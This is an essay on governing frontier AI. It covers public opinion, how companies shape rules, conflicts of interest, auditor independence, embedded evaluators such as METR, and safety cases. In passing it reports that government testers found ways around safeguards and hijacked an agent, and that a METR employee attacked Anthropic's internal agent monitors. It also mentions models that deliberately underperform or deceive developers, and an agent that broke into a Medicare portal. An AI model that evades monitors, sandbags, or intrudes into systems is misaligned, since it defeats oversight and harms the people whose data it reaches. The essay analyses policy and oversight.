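Voters might approve a dangerous technology because they want its benefits or aren't paying attention. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) discusses a poll of 3,008 registered US voters. In the poll, 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. The title goes too far, since people may worry about extinction and still consider this month's rent more urgent. Most Americans also say in polls that they want strict safety standards. But legislators respond to the issues that decide votes, so a concern that rarely decides them may have little effect.

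Company leadership does worst in this case. Leung relied on public pressure to restrain companies, and without it a developer could use its own, much higher limit on acceptable risk. Specialists might do better if they were independent and more cautious than the public, but some of the people who know most about AI are also the most eager to build it. An assembly could help inattentive citizens take the danger seriously, provided it heard from people worried about it.

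Cremer and Kemp's democratic safeguard could fail here, because a majority might knowingly choose the gamble. But there is a democratic reason to restrain that majority, because its vote, like a social licence, does not give the consent of foreigners or people not yet born. Legislators could set a maximum risk that no ordinary vote or company decision may exceed, much as constitutions protect minorities. An international agreement on the limit would be better still.

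### If the public refuses a beneficial technology

Cremer and Kemp acknowledge a common complaint that citizens are far too cautious about nuclear power and genetically modified organisms. Refusing a technology can cause deaths. If a technology would save 500,000 lives a year, a ten-year ban would lead to five million deaths. That is about the same as the expected number of deaths from a 0.06% chance of killing all eight billion people alive.

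If the public's refusal were unjustified, companies would keep arguing for the product and might eventually win. But their persistence and money would also help them overcome a justified refusal, and the public cannot be sure in advance which kind it is making. Specialists can correct a refusal based on a factual mistake, such as how much radiation a reactor releases, but they have no such authority over people who understand the facts and still don't want the technology. Assemblies look most promising for avoiding unjustified refusals, since participants in the Stanford forum were willing to accept riskier uses of AI once they could attach conditions.

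A mistaken ban causes deaths for as long as it lasts, but legislators can lift it, whereas nobody can reverse an extinction caused by a mistaken approval. Governments should therefore set a high bar for approving grave risks and make bans easy to reconsider, for instance by giving each one an expiry date, as the Cambridge city council did with its 1976 moratorium on DNA experiments.

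## How should companies take part in writing the rules?

Once a legislature has decided how much risk is acceptable, someone still has to write rules that keep companies within the limit. These might cover which tests a model must pass, how soon a company must report an incident and who may see the results. Officials need engineers' help with this, and they can get it in ways that give companies very different amounts of power:

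| What companies do | What officials gain | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer questions | Specific facts, such as test results and costs | Officials may not know what to ask |
| Comment on a draft | Warnings about mistakes and impractical deadlines | Companies may swamp other commenters, or comment in private |
| Sit on an advisory committee | Expert judgement, with a chance to ask follow-up questions | Members may favour a company that pays them |
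| Negotiate a code | Knowledge of what is feasible, and some commitment to comply | Companies may bargain away protections for people who are not in the room |
| Write the commitments | Promises that companies are willing to make | Companies may leave out anything they dislike |

Companies have more control over the subject of the rule further down the table. Officials have already chosen the topic when they ask a company about its tests, but a company that writes the first draft chooses the topic for everyone else.

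Companies' comments on draft rules are most useful when everyone can read them. In the summer of 2026, the Trump administration wrote a framework for reviewing frontier models. Fortune (2026) reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic saw a draft and submitted edits in late July. The administration then announced that it had finished the framework but did not say what was in it. The edits may have been sensible corrections, but outsiders had no way to check. Officials could have avoided this problem by publishing the draft and each company's edits, with any dangerous technical details removed.

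### What drug committees show about financial ties

The best evidence on conflicts of interest comes from medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts to vote on questions such as whether a drug is safe and effective. It usually follows their advice, though it does not have to. Many of these experts have consulted for drug companies, received research money from them or owned their shares, so researchers can compare how people with and without such ties voted.

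In *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at Food and Drug Administration Drug Advisory Committee Meetings* (2006), Peter Lurie and colleagues studied 221 meetings held from 2001 to 2004. At least one voter disclosed a conflict in 73% of the meetings, but only 1% of committee members had to withdraw. In the 76 meetings with votes on specific drugs, the link between conflicts and votes was weak. By one method, voters with a conflict were about 10% more likely to favour the drug, but another method found no significant link. Excluding everyone with a conflict would have made most votes less favourable to the drug, but would not have changed the majority at any meeting.

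In *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees*, Genevieve Pham-Kanter (2014) analysed 15,739 votes that 1,379 members cast at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. Compared with members without financial ties, those with ties only to the company that made the drug had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour, and those who served on an advisory board for that company alone had 4.97 times the odds. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors did not vote significantly differently from members without ties.

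By these figures, if a member without ties had a 50% chance of supporting a drug, a member with ties only to its maker would have a 60% chance, and one who sat only on that company's advisory board would have an 83% chance. Money may not have caused the whole difference, because a company may hire experts who already like its products. Either way, a committee with many such members would lean towards the company.

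This lean affects the outcome more when more members share it. On a committee of 11 whose members vote independently, each with an even chance of voting yes, the chance of a majority for the drug is 50%. If two members have a 60% chance of voting yes, the chance of a majority rises only to about 55%. If all 11 do, it rises to about 75%.

An AI committee could easily resemble the last of these, because many leading researchers have worked for one of a few companies, own shares in one or depend on one for computing power. Pham-Kanter's reassuring result about people with several ties may not apply to such a committee. A drug committee judges one company's product, so a member who works for both that company and its competitors has interests on both sides. But a rule on frontier AI would usually affect the whole industry, so a researcher with shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic might gain from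 a weak rule through both holdings.

### Disclosure, recusal and testimony without a vote

The simplest rule on conflicts of interest is to make experts disclose them. This helps outsiders scrutinise their advice, but it can backfire. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked people to guess the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen the jar more closely. Advisers who earned more when the guess was accurate suggested about $16 on average. Those who earned more when the guess was high suggested about $20, and those who also had to disclose this incentive suggested about $24. Advisers may feel freer to exaggerate once they have warned their listeners. The people guessing discounted the advice after the disclosure, but not by enough to offset the exaggeration.

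Recusal, in which an expert with a conflict of interest withdraws from a decision, avoids this problem but can leave too few experts. US law generally bars government employees, including outside experts who serve temporarily on committees, from working on matters that affect their own finances. An agency can waive the rule if it judges that its need for the person's expertise outweighs the risk from the conflict. Congress limited these waivers at the FDA in 2007, then removed the limit in 2012 after complaints that the agency was struggling to fill committee seats.

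Many FDA committees have an industry representative who can speak but not vote. This arrangement seems the most promising for AI. Developers could explain their tests, answer questions and correct mistakes in public, then leave the vote to others. The voters could include specialists in biosecurity, aviation safety, statistics and computer security who have no stake in an AI company. They would know less than the developers about how the models work, but the developers would be there to explain.

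Anyone with financial ties to a company, or a large stake in a direct competitor, should also withdraw from decisions about that company's model. Ties to a university department that accepted free computing power from the company years ago are less serious, and disclosure is probably enough. If officials disqualified everyone with a past connection, they would lose former employees, who are often best able to recognise a misleading answer.

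The same rules should apply to the officials who receive the advice. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists Scott Kupor among the vice-chairs of the federal AI task force. Kupor was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a backer of Leading the Future. His experience may be useful to the government and does not show that he favours the firm, but the public needs to know what financial interests remain and which decisions he must stay out of because of them.

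### The European Union's code of practice

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets duties for companies that provide general-purpose AI models. For example, providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning risks with a large effect across the EU. The act gives little detail on how to do this, but it requires the AI Office, part of the European Commission, to encourage the drafting of a code of practice that companies can follow to show that they comply.

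The AI Office gave the drafting to 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs, mostly academics and policy researchers. They included Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Nearly 1,000 people from companies, universities, campaign groups and other organisations signed up to take part. Work began on 30 September 2024, and the chairs published drafts in November, December and March, collecting comments after each. The final code appeared on 10 July 2025, over two months late.

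Companies therefore negotiated over a text that other people wrote. But the chairs also held separate workshops with the companies that provide the models. This made sense because those companies had to carry out the measures and knew most about whether they would work. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, complained in *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025) that this gave the largest companies far better access than anyone else. Civil society groups mostly had to rely on written comments and large online meetings, where participants voted on which questions the chairs should answer.

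One of the most disputed changes concerned discrimination. Under the second draft, companies had to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination, but the third made this optional. In the final code, companies must always assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. Companies had pressed for a shorter list, so they may plausibly have influenced the change. But the chairs could also have decided independently to concentrate on dangers specific to the most capable models, and the change did not remove any of the risks most likely to threaten human survival.

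The code also kept a requirement that outside evaluators test the riskiest models, although Google had criticised it. A company can skip this testing if its model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator after a genuine search. The final version of California's SB 53 does not require independent audits.

Perhaps the most important concession, though it attracted less attention, was to let each company define the level of systemic risk it considers acceptable and then justify that level to the AI Office. Officials can question the company's reasoning, but they start from the level it chose. The chairs had little authority to impose a limit because the law they were deciding how to carry out had not set one. If the European Parliament had set a limit, companies would have negotiated over how to meet it, as the ozone treaty's technical panels did.

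By August 2025, about two dozen companies had signed the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French company Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Meta still had to obey the act, but it would have to show its compliance in some other way.

The duties for new models took effect that month, but the Commission could not fine providers until 2 August 2026. The AI Office said that until then it would help signatories acting in good faith and would not penalise them for failing to carry out every measure immediately. The Commission can now fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the act, but not for breaching the code alone, which is voluntary. It has had these powers for only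 four months, too short a time to show whether companies that signed the code are safer than those that did not, or whether the Commission will challenge a large company's view of acceptable risk.

### The White House accord

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, helped write the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the American counterpart to the code that Meta had rejected in Europe. President Trump and six companies signed it on 29 September 2026. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to a conversation between Zuckerberg and the speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, at a state dinner the week before. Zuckerberg then circulated a draft (Stan, 2026, *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). Nvidia's Jensen Huang gathered support for it, and he and administration officials reportedly helped shape the text.

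The accord takes up one page, plus signatures. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking into other systems.
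2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure the company acts on them.

The chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The leaders of Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House lunch but did not sign. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards and acknowledged that it might make sense to turn the four layers into law over time.

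The accord sets no penalties. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Read the deal*, report that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". The Federal Trade Commission can sometimes sue a company that deceives its customers about a public promise. But this promise is vague, which leaves companies a lot of room to act without breaking it.

For example, the auditor must assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", according to the text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. The company decides what it intends, so it could meet its commitment with weak controls that work as designed. The text also does not set a level of danger at which a company must stop training or withhold a model, or require anyone to publish the auditor's findings.

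The accord also does not define independence. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it does not say who is qualified to do an assessment or how to handle conflicts of interest, so an auditor might check controls it helped design. Desai runs a company that sells AI assessments and would probably benefit from stricter requirements, but anyone can confirm the gap by reading the accord. The board committee may also have limited independence. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls most shareholder votes and can replace directors who disagree with him.

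The accord originally had no deadlines either. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December and agreed on some dates. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce how it will introduce technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review its compliance. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The deadline for hiring them is also a month before the deadline for the standards they are supposed to check, which gives a company time to choose standards it knows it can meet.

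Still, the dates are an improvement, because journalists can ask each company on 1 January whom it has hired. The government used a vague public promise to obtain more specific ones, which companies might have resisted in September but found awkward to refuse in December.

The larger loss may be what the drafters left out. The accord contains neither the government power to block models nor the limits on pace that Amodei had asked for. Amodei signed it anyway and called it only "a start", while Sacks presented it as the industry "accepting responsibility", according to Basu. Zuckerberg, who had distanced Meta from calls for a slowdown, also called it a start. Amodei and Zuckerberg wanted very different rules, but both could sign because the accord left out what they disagreed about.

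A common weakness of agreements that need everyone's consent is that the most reluctant company sets the standard. If one company would accept audits every three months, another every year and a third only every five years, the only schedule all three would sign is every five years. In this case, one of the companies most opposed to a slowdown also wrote the first draft.

### The case for negotiating with companies

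Defenders of negotiated rules argue that such rules are quicker to write, more practical and easier to enforce, because companies are more willing to obey rules they helped to make. The accord took about a week, though it postponed most of the difficult decisions. The European code took more than nine months, still less time than many laws take, and its chairs could change measures that engineers showed were unworkable.

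The United States has tested whether negotiating rules with companies saves time. Under the Negotiated Rulemaking Act of 1990, an agency can bring companies, campaigners and other affected groups together to agree on a draft, which it then publishes for comment. In *Assessing Consensus*, Cary Coglianese (1997) compared rules that the Environmental Protection Agency had negotiated with its other rules. The negotiated rules took nearly three years on average, almost as long as the others. Six of the 12 led to lawsuits, compared with about a quarter of the agency's significant rules overall. Philip Harter, a lawyer who had promoted the method, disputed how Coglianese measured both the time and the lawsuits. The agency may also have chosen to negotiate where it already expected trouble, but the results give little support to the idea that negotiation reliably saves time or prevents disputes.

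There is better evidence that negotiation makes participants more satisfied. Jody Freeman and Laura Langbein (2000), in *Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit*, found that people who negotiated a rule rated the process and the result more highly than people who took part in ordinary rulemaking. Greater satisfaction could make companies more willing to comply. But participants can also be satisfied because they have passed the costs on to people who were not part of the negotiation.

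Negotiation is also safer when companies would prefer a compromise to what happens if the talks fail. The AI Act let the Commission write its own binding rules if the code was late or inadequate, and companies that refused to sign still had to obey the law. A company in Europe therefore could not escape regulation by refusing to agree. In Washington, Trump had promised on the morning of the signing never to "stifle" AI. The companies knew that without an agreement there would probably be no federal rule, so the government had little to bargain with.

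### Giving public interest groups the same access

*Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite, proposes a way to keep the benefits of negotiation while making capture harder. Its starting point is that regulators and companies often do better by cooperating. If a company honestly tries to obey the rules and the regulator forgives small mistakes, both save money on lawyers and inspections, and the public may get more safety. Cooperation works best when the same people deal with each other for years, because each side can later punish the other for taking advantage.

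However, the same long relationship makes capture easier. An official who is used to forgiving honest mistakes may start to excuse misconduct presented as a mistake, and outsiders will find it hard to tell which is happening. Rotating staff or banning private meetings would reduce this danger but also destroy the trust that made cooperation possible.

Ayres and Braithwaite propose "tripartism", which adds a public interest group as a third party. The group would see all the information that the regulator sees, join the negotiations between the regulator and the company, and have the same power as the regulator to take the company to court. If an official let a company break the law, the group could find out and act. A company would therefore gain less from influencing the official, because it would also have to win over the group.

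A company might try to win over the public interest groups that help to regulate it. Ayres and Braithwaite want groups to compete for this role, so that a rival can replace one that becomes too friendly with the company. The risk is obvious in AI, where Anthropic helps to fund Public First Action. Such a group might be right about most things and still be lenient with its donor. Wei and colleagues recommend stronger ethics rules, better access for civil society, and funding that does not depend on AI companies. A small levy on developers, distributed by an independent body, could pay for the technical staff that most groups lack.

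A group can also be too hostile. It might reject a sensible compromise to please its supporters, or sue so often that companies stop sharing information. Ayres and Braithwaite would accept some of this to make the regulator harder to capture. Some AI test results are too dangerous to publish, so the group would also need a few people with security clearance. They could read the full results, argue with the company and the regulator in private, and then tell the public whether they agreed with the decision.

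In Europe, tripartism would have put campaigners in the workshops with model providers, and would now let them see how each company justifies the limit on risk it sets for itself. In the United States, a campaign group could receive the auditors' reports and attend the meetings where companies update their standards. The right to sue would be of little use there until Congress turned the accord's four layers into legal duties, because a court cannot enforce a promise that is only morally binding.

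## How can regulators check what companies tell them?

A legal duty is useful only if someone can tell whether a company has met it, but most of the evidence about a frontier model is on the company's computers. A regulator can employ experts to test the model, require an outside audit, place evaluators inside the company or order the company to disclose the evidence.

### Compulsory disclosure

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to review it every year. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The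 maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the main duties.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) by The Paypers. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

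A deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident gives the company little reason to search its records quickly. OpenAI took weeks to discover the Medicare breach, then waited at least 29 days to tell Australia. That wait was longer than California or New York would allow for a critical safety incident. But the breach probably did not count as one in California, where the definition mostly covers deaths, injuries and models that deceive their developers in ways that make a catastrophe more likely. Legislators could reduce delays in discovery by requiring companies to search their logs at fixed intervals and state what they looked for.

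A company can also disclose something true and still mislead people. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with a private version that Anthropic showed to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. In the private version, the company's central estimate was just below 2. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that the speedup might plausibly have exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models in mid-July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early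 warning threshold.

### Protection for whistleblowers

Employees can reveal what a company leaves out of its reports. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees brought 17% of them to light, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of financial markets. Employees revealed a much larger share in healthcare, where whistleblowers are often legally entitled to part of the money the government recovers.

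California's SB 53 forbids AI developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. These employees may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager who can investigate. They can sue if the company retaliates, but the law offers no reward for reporting. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give the person who used it monthly updates. California already protected staff who reported illegal conduct, but a company can do something very dangerous with AI without breaking any law.

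The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining, so he might not have qualified. It also does not cover people who take their concerns to a journalist, as the anonymous staff at Anthropic and OpenAI did in November. Employees can also have financial reasons to stay silent. Until 2024, OpenAI had departing staff sign agreements that put their vested shares at risk if they criticised the company.

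### Government experts

A government that employs its own specialists can test AI models itself instead of relying on companies' reports. In 2023 Britain founded what is now the AI Security Institute, which had more than 100 technical staff by 2025. Several came from AI companies, because few other people had the necessary skills. Jade Leung, who argued in 2018 that companies should lead the early governance of AI, worked at OpenAI before she became the institute's chief technology officer. The American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Department of Commerce and has had far fewer people.

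The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) have both found problems that companies missed. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), OpenAI describes giving CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on a customer's behalf. CAISI's staff found two security flaws that they could combine with another form of attack to take control of the computer about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. AISI, using non-public details of OpenAI's safeguards, sent the company more than a dozen reports of ways to get round its protections against biological misuse.

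However, neither the British nor the American government set up its institute with the power to demand access to a model or block its release. The institutes therefore negotiated agreements with companies, which could decide what to share and when. In 2025 Google confirmed to TIME that it had given the British institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing the model. An institute that relies on such agreements has a reason to avoid embarrassing a company whose next model it wants to test. There is no public evidence that either institute has softened a finding for this reason, but outsiders would find that hard to detect.

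The European Union has stronger powers. Under the AI Act, the Commission can require documents from a company, evaluate its model and fine it for refusing access. Using these powers takes technical expertise, some of which the EU's AI Office buys from outside. METR, for example, has a contract to advise the office on assessing the risk of losing control of AI.

### What happened when Gujarat changed how it paid auditors

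The best evidence on third-party audits comes from pollution regulation in Gujarat, India. Certain factories there had to hire an auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation might lose a customer.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative with the regulator. They took 473 factories and randomly selected about half for a new system that ran for two years:

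1. The researchers and regulator assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
2. A common fund paid every auditor a fixed fee.
3. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit on particles in their smoke, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

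Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had complied. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and were more truthful under the new one, which suggests that the rules, and not just the choice of auditor, made reports more truthful. The factories also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, a modest change relative to the usual differences between factories. The dirtiest factories made the largest cuts.

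Duflo and colleagues introduced most of these changes together, so their experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. A regulator that copied only the common fund might get a smaller improvement. The regulator in the experiment could already impose heavy penalties on the worst polluters, including closure. Without that threat, more honest reports might have had less effect on pollution.

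### How AI audits compare

AI companies still choose their own auditors, as Gujarat's factories did before the experiment. The White House accord leaves each company to hire an auditor by 31 December. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as the company's evaluators. METR takes no fee, which removes one of the pressures on auditors in Gujarat. But no common fund pays for these evaluations, and Anthropic's plans do not include having a second team repeat a random sample of the work.

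Evaluators differ in their ties to Anthropic. Under Anthropic's stated criteria, an evaluator should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. In December 2025, Accenture, one of the evaluators, formed a business group with Anthropic to help Accenture's clients use Claude. This work may bring in a small part of Accenture's revenue, so the firm can survive without it, but it still has a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

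Repeating an AI test is also harder than measuring smoke again. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports several problems that Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face raised in October. Evaluators use inconsistent methods, so their results are hard to compare. To reproduce a test, they may need the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. They also need to test the software around the model, because a weaker model with better software can outperform a stronger one. A regulator could standardise some methods before assigning evaluators at random.

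Governments could also license private verifiers, as Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). The government would set the required outcome, and each AI company would have to buy oversight from a licensed verifier. Verifiers could compete to find better methods and might pay engineers more than a government can. But if AI companies choose their verifiers, the verifiers could also compete to be lenient. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes protecting certified companies from some lawsuits, which would make a lenient certificate even more valuable. Gujarat's results suggest that the government should assign the verifiers itself and check their work.

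### Bank supervisors and embedded evaluators

An auditor who visits once a year mostly sees what the company has prepared for the visit. For a 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage risk assessment, METR relied on existing internal documents, written answers and interviews with key staff. METR acknowledged that its methods would not have been robust to a developer trying to game the review. An evaluator embedded in the company is more likely to notice things that nobody thought to disclose.

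Amodei's precedent for such evaluators is bank supervision. American regulators keep teams of examiners at the largest banks, where they can read internal records and question staff throughout the year. The banks cannot refuse or remove them. But the examiners' reports are mostly confidential, so the public has to trust the regulator to act on them.

Regulators with access to a company have not always acted on its problems. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to investigate why its supervisors had missed the dangers before the financial crisis. Beim found that they deferred too much to banks and to their own superiors, and one person told him that capture set in within weeks of starting the job. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings. Supervisors had noticed many of the bank's problems but had not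 forced it to fix them quickly enough.

In September, Anthropic promised to let evaluators verify that it followed its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess how it trains models as well as the finished products. By October, six employees of the evaluator METR had company equipment and workspace, EconoTimes reports, and could use internal tools with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require METR to remove sensitive information in categories they agreed on beforehand, but Anthropic decides what falls into those categories.

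The first large assessment showed how much this power matters. METR's team, equivalent to two and a half full-time staff, worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks and interviewed Anthropic employees about 15 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The evaluators concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were very uncertain, and would not have been surprised if the rate were near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

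Readers cannot easily check this estimate because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster, which is a reasonable concern when the subject is how to speed up AI research. METR had the right to disclose the removal and whether its conclusions depended on the removed material.

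Deeper access may make this problem worse, because evaluators see more that a company wants to keep secret. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered an earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, said the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from any exceptions marked in the text. One solution would be to let a government institute read the full evidence and state publicly whether that evidence supports the published findings.

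Even short placements can uncover weaknesses. METR's *Updates* describes a three-week exercise in which one of its employees attacked the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, an employee of METR and another from Redwood Research, a safety research group, did the same at OpenAI. Outside evaluators can also become targets. Earlier in the year, attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models, though METR believes they did not reach any sensitive information.

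### OpenAI's more limited programme

Sam Altman matched Anthropic's commitment in September and promised evaluators "employee level" access. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo Research (which studies deception by AI models) and Goodfire (which studies how models work internally). NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive than Altman promised.

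Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the assessors are credible and their investigations valuable, but agrees that OpenAI has not yet kept Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI described the programme as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention the pledge. The accord commits companies to much less, so a company can satisfy it without giving any outsider the access an employee has. OpenAI could still use the pilot as a first step towards the pledge, and the access it grants in the next phase will show whether it has done so.

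### How independent is METR?

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, told the companies in September to stop pretending that METR was independent. Erickson quotes him in The Alpena News as calling METR "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff".

METR's account of its funding addresses part of this criticism. Its donors include large foundations, individuals and the British AI Security Institute. It has not accepted money from AI companies, and it refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers. It does accept free use of the companies' models, and it promises to disclose any conflict of interest it cannot remove. In August, METR reported that it had secured about $71 million in commitments over six months, which should make it less dependent on any single source.

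But the point about investors has some basis. METR thanks donors who followed recommendations from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Erickson says directs the giving of Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic. METR says it bans money from a developer's employees but does not mention the developer's investors. This does not show that Tallinn influences METR's findings, and an investor who worries about AI may want harsh findings. METR could remove much of the doubt by publishing how much each donor gave.

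Evaluators may also have personal ties to the companies they check. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works in a building that hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. The field is small, so a regulator that excluded everyone with friends at an AI company might have few qualified people left. But METR could at least avoid assigning staff to companies where their partners or close friends work.

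METR's published findings are also evidence of its independence, especially when they hurt a company's interests. METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's reasoning, which a captive evaluator would be less likely to do. The estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled is weaker evidence, because it supports Amodei's case for slowing down.

A regulator can judge any evaluator by asking who pays it, who appoints and can dismiss it, what it may see, and what it may publish:

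| Arrangement | Payment | Appointment and dismissal | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The factory | The factory | Factory visits and measurements | Report to the regulator |
| Gujarat, new system | A common fund | Random assignment | The same, with repeat measurements | Report to the regulator |
| US bank supervisors | Government agencies, some funded by fees on banks | The government | A legal right to the bank's records | Mostly confidential |
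| METR at Anthropic | METR's donors, with free use of models | Anthropic chose METR and can end the arrangement | Similar to Anthropic's own risk staff, by agreement | Public, but Anthropic can remove some information |

METR does well on payment and access. Its weakest point, as Gyges emphasises, is dismissal, because Anthropic made the commitment voluntarily and can withdraw it. An evaluator who might lose access has a reason to be tactful, even if the company never threatens them. In November, Amodei proposed requiring embedded evaluators by law. Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support these evaluators, including their funding and independence. The most important part would be a ban on companies removing an evaluator without a regulator's agreement.

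### Making the developer prove its case

With disclosure, audits and embedded evaluators, someone outside the company usually has to find a fault before legal action is possible. A safety case shifts this burden to the developer. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and the developer has to make it convincing before going ahead.

Britain adopted safety cases for offshore oil platforms after an explosion and fire on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. It also uses them for nuclear sites, where the Office for Nuclear Regulation has legal authority over safety, as the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mission critical* (2023) explains. If a reactor's operator cannot justify a risky step, the office can refuse permission without proving that the step would cause an accident.

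Joshua Clymer, Nick Gabrieli, David Krueger and Thomas Larsen (2024), in *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, describe four arguments that an AI developer might make:

- the model is unable to cause a catastrophe
- safeguards would stop it if it tried
- it would behave as intended even though it could do harm
- AI advisers that have earned people's trust judge it to be safe.

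Suppose a developer argues that its model cannot help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. The argument holds only if the tests covered every important step, the testers brought out the model's full ability, the model did not deliberately underperform, and nobody could make it much more capable later. If a regulator is 95% confident in each of these four claims, and they are independent, the chance that all four are true is 0.95^4, or about 81%. A model could be harmless even if one claim were false, so the remaining 19% is not the probability of a disaster, but it is too large for the argument to show that the risk is below a strict limit such as 0.06%.

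A safety case should also cover models that a company uses only internally. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal was not a public product, so a review before release would have come too late.

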